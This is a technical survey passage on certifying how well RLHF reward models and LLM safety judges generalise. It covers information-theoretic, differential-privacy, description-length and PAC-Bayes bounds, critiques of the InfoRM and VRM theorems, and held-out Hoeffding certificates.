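The Gibbs algorithm builds the noise into training itself. The developer fixes a distribution Q over weights before seeing the data (the prior), then draws weights w with probability proportional to

Q(w) × e^(−γ r̂(w)),

where r̂(w) is the training risk of w and γ controls how strongly the data influence the draw. When γ is zero the data have no effect. As γ grows, the draw concentrates on the weights with the lowest training risk.

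Xu and Raginsky derive this formula by seeking the algorithm that minimises the expected training risk plus I(S;W)/γ. Because I(S;W) depends on the unknown distribution of the comparisons, they replace it with the KL divergence from Q of the weights' distribution given S, averaged over S. This average equals I(S;W) plus a second KL divergence, so it is an upper bound on I(S;W). The Gibbs algorithm solves the modified problem exactly.

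For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected generalisation gap is at most γ/(2n). With 50,000 comparisons, keeping this bound within 5 percentage points allows γ up to 5,000, which still gives the data a strong influence. At that value, ranking one more comparison correctly makes a reward model about 11 per cent more likely relative to its prior probability, and ranking a thousand more makes it e^100 times as likely. For the log loss with margins clipped at 5, the bound becomes 25γ/(2n), so keeping it within 0.05 requires γ to be at most 200.

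The quality of the resulting model depends on the prior. Suppose Q gives some good reward model a probability of e^(−250), roughly the chance of guessing 361 coin flips correctly. If the set of possible models is countable, then by Xu and Raginsky's result the expected population risk is at most the good model's risk plus 250/γ plus γ/(2n). The sum of the two extra terms is smallest at γ = 5,000, where each is 5 points.

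Zhu and Bu (2024), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm*, start from an exact formula for the gap, (I(S;W) + L(S;W))/γ, where L(S;W) is the same KL divergence as I(S;W) with the two distributions swapped. They prove that for a fixed γ the gap is at most about γ/(4n) once n is large enough, and that a simple coin-tossing problem attains this value. The theorem does not specify how large n has to be, so a certificate has to use γ/(2n). If the γ/(4n) bound were known to hold at n = 50,000, a developer could double γ with the same guarantee.

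The main practical difficulty is that nobody can draw exactly from a Gibbs distribution over millions of weights. SGLD, the noisy training method that Harutyunyan and colleagues measured, is related to this distribution, but the γ/2n limit does not automatically extend to an approximation. Xu and Raginsky also analyse a simpler procedure, which lists the candidate models in order of preference, adds random noise to each one's training risk and returns the one with the lowest result. With their choice of noise, the guarantee at n = 50,000 allows the expected population risk to be 11 points above the best candidate's, even if that candidate is first on the list.

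### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a more widely used way of adding noise. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A weaker version, (ε,δ)-privacy, also permits a small additive error δ. The Gibbs algorithm is ε-differentially private with ε = 2γ/n when the loss is between 0 and 1.

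Steinke and Zakynthinou cite the result that ε-private training has I(S;W) of at most ε²n/2. Substituting this into the Xu–Raginsky bound for ranking errors gives

|G| ≤ √((ε²n/2) / 2n) = ε/2.

A 5-point limit therefore requires ε to be at most 0.1, which at n = 50,000 is the familiar 250 nats.

Developers who add Gaussian noise often use another measure, ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy (ρ-zCDP). It implies that replacing one comparison changes the distribution of W by a KL divergence of at most ρ. An observer who knows all the other comparisons can then learn at most ρ nats about the remaining one from W. When the comparisons are independent, summing over all n of them gives I(S;W) ≤ ρn, and the bound becomes √(ρ/2). For a 5-point limit, ρ can be at most 0.005. Strict ε-privacy implies ρ-zCDP with ρ = ε²/2, so the bound is again ε/2.

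A direct argument gives nearly the same bound without information theory. The expected gap is the average change in a model's loss on a comparison when the developer replaces that comparison in the training set with another. Under ε-privacy, the replacement can change the probability of a ranking error by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is close to ε/2 when ε is small.

| ε | Limit on the expected ranking gap |
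|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.999 |

A tiny δ barely changes these figures, but it can undermine the limit on information, because an (ε,δ)-private procedure can output its whole training set with probability δ.

The number of comparisons does not appear in the limit, so collecting more data under the same ε does not tighten it, but it does reduce the noise needed to achieve that ε. Suppose that a developer averages 50,000 gradients, each scaled down where necessary to a length of at most C, and adds normal noise to the average. Replacing one comparison moves the average by at most 2C/50,000. For ρ = 0.005, the noise in each coordinate needs a standard deviation ten times as large, or 0.0004C. Over the 2,000 coordinates of a small linear model, the noise has a typical length of only 0.018C. Over the 22.5 million weights that Verhoeven and colleagues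 trained, it is 1.9C, which exceeds the average gradient's maximum length of C. These figures are for a single training step. If training takes many steps, they must share the same ρ, so each step needs more noise.

Published private training uses weaker privacy settings. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model with few trainable weights, a linear layer on fixed features from the language model Gemma-2B. Its accuracy was 58.93 per cent at ε = 0.5 and 59.69 per cent at ε = 2.0. Even at ε = 0.5, the guaranteed limit on the generalisation gap is 24 percentage points. If the training risk matches the error rate of about 0.41 at that setting, the bound on expected population risk is 0.65, which is vacuous.

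Accuracy hardly depended on ε, which the paper attributes to the fixed features rather than the noise. A developer might therefore be able to lower ε to 0.1 with little loss of accuracy. For a reward model that misranks two comparisons in five, the limit on the expected risk would then be about 0.46, slightly better than guessing.

Some methods protect only the labels. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) defines label privacy by fixing the prompts and responses and calling two datasets neighbours if they differ in a single label. The usual method is to flip each label at random with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before training. At ε = 0.1, this flips 47.5 per cent of the labels, and 50,000 noisy labels carry at most about 62 nats of information about the originals.

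*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) tested the effect of private labels on a model with 1 billion parameters. The win rate was 0.530 at ε = 0.1, 0.554 at ε = 0.5 and 0.607 at ε = 2.0. A non-private model trained by a different method reached 0.704. The only published setting that meets the 5-point requirement, ε = 0.1, preserved little of the preference signal.

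Label privacy alone does not guarantee a small generalisation gap. A reward model could identify its training texts, score them as the base model would, and score all other texts at random. Its generalisation gap would be large even though it revealed nothing about the labels.

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) protects all of a person's data at once, which suits comparisons that share an annotator. On a summarisation task with a 2-billion-parameter model, a policy trained with its method beat the starting model in 39 per cent of cases at ε = 3 and 63 per cent at ε = 8. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) trained a policy directly on rewards at ε = 8 and raised its accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 49.1 to 51.6 per cent. At ε = 8, the bound on the generalisation gap is practically 1.

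These limits cover the worst procedure that satisfies the privacy condition, so the published models' true gaps may be small. When losses are bounded, privacy has an advantage over a limit on I(S;W) alone, because a developer can use the earlier high-probability bounds for private procedures that Xu and Raginsky mention. These bounds give a guarantee for a single run without dividing the information by the failure probability.

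Trying several settings on the same comparisons uses more of the privacy budget. By the chain rule, the information from successive runs adds up, so ten runs at ρ = 0.005 total 0.05, and the limit for a model chosen from them rises from 5 points to 16.

### Counting bits

Suppose a developer, before seeing the data, fixes a decoder that turns any string of b bits into a reward model. Training can then return at most 2^b different models. The entropy of W, and therefore I(S;W), is at most b ln 2, so the Xu–Raginsky bound on the expected gap is √(b ln 2 / 2n).

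Rounding makes a continuous model finite. Xu and Raginsky round a vector of d weights to the nearest point on a grid fine enough that no vector moves by more than 1/√n. If the vector has length at most 1, the rounded weights carry at most d × ln(2√(dn)) nats. At n = 50,000 this allows 31 weights.

Counting bits also gives a guarantee for the model actually trained. For a model chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap above t to e^(−2nt²). The probability that at least one of 2^b such models has a gap above t is therefore at most 2^b × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to β and solving for t gives

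gap ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2n), with probability at least 1 − β.

The inequality holds for all 2^b models at once, so it holds for whichever one the developer picks, however they found it. At n = 50,000 and β = 0.05, a 5-point limit allows 356 bits, compared with at most about 18 bits when only I(S;W) is known. The allowance is larger because description length limits what the procedure can return in every run, whereas mutual information can stay low even if a few runs overfit badly.

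The limit is 2.4 points for an 80-bit update to a fixed base model and 372 points for an update of two million bits, a typical size for a small LoRA adapter after compression. Lowering the second limit to 5 points would require about 277 million comparisons.

The models' codewords can differ in length if the developer uses a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The sum of 2^(−length) over all models is then at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so the developer can give each model a share β × 2^(−length) of the permitted failure probability. The formula above then holds with b as the length of the model's own codeword. The limit is looser for models with longer codewords, but the developer can still use them.

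The description-length bound is a special case of a PAC-Bayes bound, whose complexity term is KL(P‖Q), where Q is a prior over models fixed in advance and P is the distribution over models that training produces. If training returns a single model and the prior gives it probability 2^(−b), the KL divergence is exactly b ln 2. Averaged over training sets, the KL divergence equals I(S;W), the mutual information between the training set S and the trained model W, plus the divergence of the average output distribution from the prior. Mutual information is therefore the smallest average KL divergence that any prior could achieve. Achieving it would require using the average output distribution as the prior, and the developer doesn't know that distribution. A description-length certificate uses a known prior instead, so the developer can compute it, but its average KL divergence is larger than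 I(S;W).

A reward model can also be described by a few training examples instead of its weights. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that if a learner's output depends on only k of its n training examples, then CMI is at most k ln(2n). This covers a language model that judges responses with the help of k worked examples in its prompt, chosen from the training comparisons. At n = 50,000, each example adds about 11.5 nats to the CMI bound, so up to five examples keep the expected gap within 5 points. The counting argument also gives a bound for a single model. There are 50,000^5 ways to choose five comparisons in order, equivalent to 78 bits, and the developer can measure the error on the other 49,995. With 95 per cent confidence, the error on new comparisons is at most 2.4 points higher than the measured error.

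Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, certified the wording of a prompt. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to recognise hate speech, and their prior was the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt. An automatic search that minimised the bound found "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits to encode when the prior already mentions the task. With about 160 examples, the upper bound on the error was 0.468 at 90 per cent confidence, and the test error was 0.112. When the search maximised accuracy alone, it found a long prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics and took about 120 bits to encode. This prompt had a lower training error, but its test error was 0.141 and its bound was above 1.

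### Certificates for safety judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) used description length to certify safety judges, language models that classify a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. They adapted each of five existing judges to four datasets of 792 to 300,567 examples. The judges were Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion.

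The adapters differ greatly in size. Ordinary LoRA adds two thin matrices to each weight matrix in the network. LoRA-XS trains only a tiny square matrix in a space derived from the original weights. TinyLoRA trains only one or a few numbers, each multiplying a fixed random pattern of changes. In its tied version, all the weight matrices in a layer share these numbers.

Lamb and colleagues rounded the adapter's numbers to 2 or 4 bits each after ordinary training. At 2 bits, each number is −1, 0 or 1 times a scale. A scale takes 16 bits, so the scales take up most of the storage when every layer has its own. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, which has 32 layers, an adapter with one number per layer needs 64 bits for the numbers and 512 for the scales. The team's variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole network, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

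For a certificate to be valid, its bit count must include every part of the description that depends on the data, including the numbers, the scale, the random seed, the length of the description and the choice of settings. For an 80-bit update, recording the length takes 11 more bits, which raises the limit for 50,000 comparisons from 2.4 points to 2.6. Recording which of K settings the developer chose takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, so a search over 1,000 settings adds only ten bits. Under differential privacy, a search of that size could use up the whole privacy budget. The base model, the random patterns and the decompression program add no bits because they are fixed in advance.

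The limits in the paper use a sharper inequality than the square-root formula. It has the same form as the coin-divergence bound of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, but with the description length in place of I(S;W) and a small term for the confidence level. It was on average about 1.5 points tighter than square-root bounds. Each rounded range in the table covers the five judges, and every limit holds with 95 per cent confidence.

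| Dataset | Training examples | Certified error limit, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360 to 0.395 | 0.143 to 0.204 | 0.087 to 0.112 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.258 to 0.305 | 0.134 to 0.202 | 0.080 to 0.116 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 0.178 to 0.322 | 0.139 to 0.282 | 0.106 to 0.118 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169 to 0.226 | 0.162 to 0.213 | 0.140 to 0.146 |

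The certified limits were within two points of the test error on BeaverTails but 19 to 24 points above it on Egida. On Egida, for example, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard had a limit of 0.394 and a test error of 0.204. The square-root formula explains the difference, since with 792 examples even 80 bits add 19 points to the limit.

Ordinary LoRA had a limit of 1.000 for every judge on every dataset. On BeaverTails, its compressed adapters took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, far too many for a tighter limit even with 300,000 examples. LoRA-GT had the tightest limit in all 40 combinations of judge, dataset and loss. Adapter size predicted the tightness of the limit better than judge size did.

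The small LoRA-GT adapters were less accurate than ordinary LoRA adapters. On BeaverTails, their test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher, and most of that difference existed before rounding. The gap was 3 to 9 points on the two smallest datasets and reached 16 points for the smallest Llama Guard on Aegis. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because the LoRA results come from the settings with the lowest test error, while the LoRA-GT results come from those with the tightest limit.

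The judge with the tightest limit is not always the most accurate. For the smallest Llama Guard on Aegis, LoRA-XS had a test error of 0.185 and a limit of 0.382, whereas LoRA-GT had a test error of 0.282 and a limit of 0.322. A developer who chose between them by the certificate would have deployed LoRA-GT, which made about 50% more errors on the test set.

Rounding involves a similar trade-off. At 2 bits it raised the average training loss by 0.065, even after a search for the best scale, compared with 0.004 at 4 bits. The saving in bits outweighed the extra errors on the two small datasets, but on the two large ones each bit adds so little to the limit that 4-bit rounding usually gave a tighter one. The certificate applies only to the rounded model, so a developer would also have to use that model as the target for policy optimisation.

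Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. For a reward model it would be (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the annotator's choice. It reflects the model's confidence but never exceeds 1, so the developer does not have to clip the margins as with the log loss. The test for a vacuous limit is stricter, because a model that always answers 0.5 has a Brier loss of only 0.25. The LoRA-GT limits were between 0.129 and 0.160 on BeaverTails. On Egida they were between 0.307 and 0.337, too high to show that the judges' probabilities were better than a constant 0.5.

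### Certificates for policies with a checkable reward

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies the same method to policies. In this setting a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on code, so there is no reward model to overfit. The remaining risk is that the policy does well on its training prompts and badly on new ones.

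A policy samples its answers at random, so its score on a given prompt varies. Zhu and colleagues handle this by drawing the random numbers for sampling in advance, from a distribution that does not depend on the policy. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the weights, so the usual counting argument applies. With 64 answers per prompt, the sampling error was negligible.

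Training a very small adapter directly by reinforcement learning gave poor results, so a large LoRA adapter was trained first and used as a teacher for a small TinyLoRA student. The student generated its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each word or word fragment. The bound remains valid because its complexity penalty depends only on the final model, not on the search that led to it. The student had 3,984 trainable parameters, each rounded to one of five values, and its compressed length was between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. It kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. Without the teacher, the certified accuracy was 15 per cent lower on average.

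Zhu and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In all four areas, the certified accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy and within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. Ordinary LoRA again gave vacuous limits.

These certificates required 439,000 to 2.5 million training prompts in each area. With 50,000 comparisons, the limit would be 15 points for an update of 3,426 bits and 24 points for one of 7,987 bits. A reward model would therefore need either a much smaller update or several times as many comparisons.

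The certified quantity is the expected reward on the trained policy's own answers, which a certificate for a reward model does not cover. The checker makes this certification possible because it can grade any answer the policy writes.

### Conditions for a Bradley–Terry reward model

The judges in Lamb and colleagues' study classify one item at a time, and the rewards in Zhu and colleagues' study come from programs, so neither study tested a Bradley–Terry reward model, but the mathematics is easy to apply to one. The developer trains with the log loss, rounds the update, counts the ranking errors on the training comparisons and adds a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe the update. If the training risk is 0.33 and the description takes 91 bits in all, the population risk is at most 0.356 with 95 per cent confidence.

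The certificate requires independent comparisons. If the 50,000 comparisons come from rankings of four responses and each prompt counts as one example, the amount the bound adds to the training risk for an 80-bit update rises from 2.4 percentage points to 5.9. With rankings of nine responses, it rises to 14.5 points, and a reward model with a training risk of 0.33 is barely certified to beat guessing.

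The training comparisons must not have influenced the base model. Lamb and colleagues point out that the model may contain a great deal of information about this kind of data, as long as it is independent of the particular sample. Suppose the 50,000 labels are coin flips and the base model has already memorised them. It then needs no update, and the formula limits its population risk to 0.55 per cent, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Developers can rule out such influence by collecting new comparisons after fixing the base model. It is harder to rule out with a public preference dataset, which may have been in the base model's training data, or when a company trains in rounds and starts each one from a model that has already learned from earlier comparisons.

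The output layer is another difficulty because a reward model usually replaces the language model's last layer with a new one that produces a single score. A new layer with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, and those bits alone loosen the bound by 67 points at n = 50,000. The safety judges avoid this problem because they answer in words, using the layer they already have. A reward model could do the same if its score were the log-odds of answering "good" rather than "bad". The developer could also start from an existing reward model trained on other people's comparisons, as Lamb and colleagues started from existing safety judges.

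It is less certain that such a small update could make a reward model accurate enough. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard could already recognise unsafe text, so the adapters only had to adjust them to new rules. If the starting model's ranking of responses is already close to what the annotators want, 80 bits may be enough to correct a general tendency, such as being too lenient towards long answers. But 80 bits could not store many separate facts about what people prefer in different situations. The 59 per cent accuracy of the private linear model shows how little a restricted reward model can achieve when its starting features are not good enough, although part of the shortfall may have come from the noise.

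A small update also leaves most of the starting model's biases in place. The certificate cannot detect those that the annotators share, such as a bias towards flattery.

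## Generalisation bounds already published for reward models

Some papers on reward models include their own generalisation bounds, and two of these bounds rely on information theory. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) each propose a new way of training reward models and use a bound to argue that it should generalise well. Neither paper offers its bound as a certificate or calculates the bound's value for a trained model, but a developer looking for a certificate might well start with a bound written for reward models.

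### The information bottleneck

InfoRM adds an information bottleneck to an ordinary reward model. The idea is to compress each input into a representation that keeps what is needed to predict the label and discards the rest. Let X be the text of one comparison, T its representation and Y its label. The aim of training is to maximise

I(T;Y) − c × I(X;T|Y),

where c sets the strength of the compression. The first term rewards the representation for predicting the annotator's choice, and the second charges it for revealing anything else about the text.

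Both terms are hard to calculate, so Miao and colleagues optimise a substitute. For each response, a language model produces a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate of the representation. The reward model samples the coordinates from these normal distributions, and a small network turns them into a score. The loss is the usual log loss plus c times the KL divergence of each response's distribution from a standard normal. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the divergence and carries no information about the response, while one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.82 nats. The total divergence, averaged over responses, is an upper bound on I(X;T).

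The bottleneck is meant to filter out spurious features such as length, but its objective does not distinguish them from genuine features if both predict the label. If annotators pick the longer response in 60 per cent of comparisons, recording which response is longer takes only one bit and helps to predict Y. A strong bottleneck might keep that bit and discard subtler evidence of quality that takes more information to represent.

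### Information about an input and information about the dataset

The theorem in InfoRM states that

expected gap ≤ η^(L/2) × √(2σ² ln I(X;T) / n),

where L is the number of layers that lose information and η is a constant below 1. The formula resembles the Xu–Raginsky bound, but it has an extra factor for depth, and ln I(X;T) takes the place of I(S;W).

I(X;T) measures how much the representation of one comparison reveals about that comparison's text, while I(S;W) measures how much the weights reveal about the whole training set. An untrained model that copies every text into its representation has a very large I(X;T), but its I(S;W) and generalisation gap are both zero.

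The opposite case shows that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose the labels are coin flips and the encoder has memorised whether each training response won or lost. It represents a winner by 1 and a loser by 0, and gives any other response an arbitrary 0 or 1. Its outputs for the two responses in a comparison then carry at most 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats, between them. With 50,000 comparisons and the 0–1 loss, the formula limits the gap between training and population risk to 0.37 percentage points, even without the logarithm and the depth factor, which would both lower the limit further. But the training risk is zero and the population risk is at least 0.5, so the true gap is at least 50 points.

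### A theorem about camera motion

For the proof, InfoRM cites *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and Tao, 2022), a paper on estimating a camera's motion from its images and other sensor data. The theorem in that paper contains I(X;T), not its logarithm. A logarithm appears only in a corollary, which replaces I(X;T) with the log of the number of values T can take. InfoRM seems to have combined the two formulas.

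If I(X;T) is 1,000 nats and n is 50,000, the extra logarithm lowers the limit for ranking errors from 10 points to 0.8, again leaving out the depth factor. If I(X;T) is below 1 nat, the logarithm is negative and the square root is undefined. The same formula appears in the extended version of the work, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025).

The odometry theorem also has an assumption that InfoRM omits. The prediction must be a one-to-one function of the input and the weights, so that anyone who saw the prediction could recover both. This rules out the encoder that memorises wins and losses, but it also prevents the bottleneck from compressing the input. If the prediction reveals the whole input, the representation must reveal it too, so I(X;T) equals the full entropy of the input.

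Zhang, Zhang and Tao concede that the assumption may be too strict for real data. They argue that it is more plausible when the inputs are features from another network and the predictions can take many values. It is implausible for a reward model, which reduces hundreds of words to one score. A 16-bit score has at most 65,536 values, far fewer than the number of possible responses.

The odometry paper also uses X for both one input and the whole training set, so it is unclear which is meant here. The Xu–Raginsky theorem needs information about the whole set. If X is the whole set, the information adds up over the n comparisons and n cancels out. Without the depth factor, the limit for ranking errors becomes √(J/2), where J is the information per comparison. If the responses appear in random order and the representation predicts the preferred one 70 per cent of the time, J is at least 0.082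 nats and the limit is at least 20 percentage points, however many comparisons the developer collects.

### The depth factor

The factor η^(L/2) comes from *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning*, in which Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018) tried to explain why deep networks generalise well. They argue that each layer that loses information about its input reduces the bound, so the expected gap shrinks exponentially with depth. They add that extra layers can destroy information needed to fit the data, so a deeper network is not always better.

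InfoRM gives no value for L or η, and the result depends heavily on both. With 32 layers, the factor is 0.19 if η is 0.9 but 0.000015 if η is 0.5.

For an ordinary network the factor may well be 1. He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this kind of guaranteed reduction requires some randomness in the layers. A layer that passes on only half of its inputs cannot be inverted, but it keeps all the information about that half. InfoRM adds noise when it draws the representation, near the end of the network. Unless the language model also has random layers, only that step could justify a factor below 1.

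More seriously, Zhang, Liu and Tao hold the learned weights of the earlier layers fixed in their proof and then treat the training examples as fresh draws from the source, even though those weights were learned from the same examples. Suppose the last layer is fixed in advance and the earlier layers memorise 50,000 coin-flip labels. The proof bounds the generalisation gap by the information the last layer holds about the data, which is zero, but the true gap is 50 percentage points.

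He and colleagues derive a bound that includes the missing dependence. For any chosen layer, it is

|G| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ² (Aᵢ + Dᵢ)).

Aᵢ is the information that the later layers contain about training example i's label and its representation at the chosen layer. Dᵢ is the KL divergence, given the earlier layers, between the joint distribution of that representation and label and the corresponding distribution for a new example. In the coin-flip case, Aᵢ is zero at the last hidden layer, but Dᵢ is large because the earlier layers process training examples differently from new ones.

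At the input, the formula is the same as the individual-sample bound of Bu and colleagues, and it never gets looser at deeper layers. It is therefore a sound way to account for representations. It is not a practical certificate, because a developer would need to know how the representations vary over many training sets to calculate Dᵢ, and the result would still limit only the average gap. He and colleagues evaluate their bounds on small problems, such as telling two normal distributions apart with a linear network. Deeper and narrower networks generalised better in an example with a finite set of possible weights, but He and colleagues do not establish how widely this applies.

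### InfoRM's experimental results

The training method may work even though the theorem does not. Miao and colleagues first tested it in a simulation where a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human annotators. They trained smaller reward models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on its labels for 20,000 pairs of responses, and in one version they reversed a quarter of the labels. When they optimised a policy against an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's true score eventually fell while its measured score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, whether or not labels had been reversed.

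A later experiment with InfoRM used human comparisons, and GPT-4 judged the resulting policies. On prompts about helpfulness, the InfoRM policy won 54.5 per cent of contests against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, lost 12.0 per cent and tied the rest. When the ordinary method also penalised the policy for drifting from the starting model, InfoRM won 49.0 per cent and lost 19.5 per cent.

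Miao and colleagues repeated the comparison with four language models in 2025, and the results were more mixed. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM lost to the ordinary method with a drift penalty for two of the four models. With Qwen2.5-7B it won 29.7 per cent of contests and lost 37.8 per cent, and with Llama3-8B it won 25.1 per cent and lost 27.3 per cent. Miao and colleagues also proposed penalising responses whose representations lie far from those of the starting model's responses. With this penalty added, the Qwen policy won 33.9 per cent and lost 27.1 per cent.

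These experiments measure the quality of the optimised policy, which matters more to a developer than the generalisation gap. They are good evidence that the bottleneck often helps, at least as judged by GPT-4. But neither the win rates nor the theorem limits the error of any particular reward model.

### VRM's PAC-Bayes bound

VRM splits an annotator's judgement into prompt-dependent weights on objectives such as helpfulness and honesty, and a list of features of each response. It samples both from distributions that its encoder produces, and another network combines them into a score. For each comparison, the training loss includes three KL divergences from fixed priors, one for the distribution of the objective weights and one for the distribution of each response's features.

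The bound uses the same divergences. If D is their total over all n training comparisons, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − β,

population risk ≤ training risk + √((D + ln(1/β) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)).

The risks are ranking errors, averaged over the model's random draws. This bound appears much closer to a certificate than InfoRM's theorem, because it applies to the reward model from a single run and every term in D is already calculated during training. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that it is tighter than the bound for a traditional reward model, whose divergence they describe as fixed, but they calculate neither bound.

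The bound always exceeds 0.5, so inserting the values would not help. The features of the preferred and rejected responses have the same prior. If the model drew both from that prior, it would rank them wrongly at least half the time. To do better, the encoder has to move their distributions away from the prior, which increases D. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of an event can differ between two distributions. Here, it implies that a total divergence of k nats for one comparison lowers the probability of error by at most √(k/2). The average reduction in risk over the training set is therefore at most √(D/2n), and the bound adds back slightly more than that reduction.

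The table shows the lowest limit that the formula could give for 50,000 comparisons at 95 per cent confidence.

| Training risk | Least divergence per comparison | Lowest possible limit on population risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.020 nats | 0.502 |
| 0.30 | 0.082 nats | 0.504 |
| 0.20 | 0.193 nats | 0.511 |
| 0.10 | 0.368 nats | 0.529 |
| 0 | 0.693 nats | 0.589 |

More data would not solve the problem. D is a sum over comparisons, so it grows in proportion to n.

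The theorem is also invalid because it does not account for what the encoder has learned. The proof relies on a PAC-Bayes theorem that McAllester published in 1999, in which a single distribution over models applies to all the data. In VRM, the trained networks determine a different distribution for each comparison. The appendix derives the divergence for one comparison, then replaces it in the last step with the sum over all comparisons. The formula omits the weights of the encoder and the scoring network, although both depend on the training set.

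The formula can fail when the encoder has memorised the training responses. Suppose that every comparison pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, and annotators always choose the correct one. The encoder outputs a single feature, which is also the score. Its standard deviation is 1, and its mean is 1 for correct training answers and −1 for incorrect ones, with the signs reversed for all other responses. The divergence is then 1 nat per comparison, and the training risk is 0.079. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.786 on the population risk, but the true risk is 0.921. A valid PAC-Bayes bound would have to include a term for the learned weights, as the certificates based on description length do.

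VRM performed well as a training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated by GPT-4. On RewardBench, its accuracy on safety comparisons was 85.4 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent for an ordinary reward model, and it also did better in the other three categories. Policies trained with VRM beat those trained with an ordinary reward model on every measure except a length-adjusted win rate, where one VRM policy scored 52.0 per cent against 55.3 per cent. GPT-4 supplied the training labels, and a related model, GPT-4o, judged the policies, so these results are weaker evidence about human preferences.

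### Bounds on the whole class of models

The classical alternative to an information bound is to measure the flexibility of the whole class of models that training could return. He and colleagues list Rademacher complexity among the measures that earlier studies applied to deep networks. To calculate it for ranking errors, assign each training comparison +1 or −1 by a coin flip, multiply a model's loss on each comparison by that sign and average the results. The complexity R is the expected value of the highest average that any model in the class can achieve. With probability at least 1 − β, every model in the class then satisfies

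gap ≤ 2R + √(ln(1/β) / 2n).

This bound applies to the trained model, however the developer found it. But if the class can produce any pattern of errors on the training comparisons, R is 1/2 and the bound is above 1. A reward model with millions of trainable weights can memorise 50,000 labels, so the bound is vacuous unless the developer restricts the class.

A linear reward model on fixed features is restricted enough. Suppose that the developer sets limits in advance on the length of the weight vector and on the length of the feature differences, and that the product of the two limits is 5. No margin can then exceed 5 in size. With 50,000 comparisons and 95 per cent confidence, the standard result limits the gap in log loss to

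2 × 5/√50,000 + 5 × √(ln 20 / 100,000) = 0.072.

This is small compared with 0.693, the log loss of always predicting 50%. A developer can compute the limit without estimating any mutual information, and it holds for a single run.

The result is less useful for ranking errors. The corresponding bound counts a training comparison as an error unless the preferred response wins by a fixed margin. If that margin is 1, the population risk is at most the share of training comparisons counted as errors plus 5.0 percentage points. But many human preferences are uncertain, and a well-calibrated reward model will give them small margins. If the model misranks 28 per cent of the training comparisons and ranks another 20 per cent correctly by a margin below 1, the bound is 53 per cent. Requiring a smaller margin would count fewer correct rankings as errors, but the complexity term, which contributes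 4.5 of the 5.0 points, would grow in inverse proportion to the margin.

The features must also be independent of the training comparisons. If the developer uses the same comparisons to fine-tune the language model that produces the features, the class is no longer linear and the calculation does not apply.

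## Held-out comparisons as the alternative

Every bound so far is meant to predict a reward model's performance on new comparisons from its performance on the training comparisons. A developer could instead keep some comparisons out of training and count how many of them the finished model ranks wrongly.

### The Hoeffding certificate

Suppose that m comparisons from the source had no influence on the weights or on any choice the developer made. Let r̂ be the model's error rate on them (the held-out risk) and r its population risk. With the weights already fixed, the m losses are independent draws with mean r. Markov's inequality, applied to e^(λ(r − r̂)) for any positive λ, gives

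P(r − r̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λt) × E[e^(λ(r − r̂))] ≤ e^(−λt + λ²/8m).

The second step is the subgaussian limit from the Xu–Raginsky proof with σ = 1/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4mt, where it equals e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to β and solving for t gives the Hoeffding certificate. With probability at least 1 − β,

population risk ≤ held-out risk + √(ln(1/β) / 2m).

An allowance of 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence requires m = ln 20 / (2 × 0.05²), or about 600 held-out comparisons. The formula does not contain the model's size, the number of epochs or I(S;W), so a network that has memorised its whole training set gets the same allowance as one with 22 weights.

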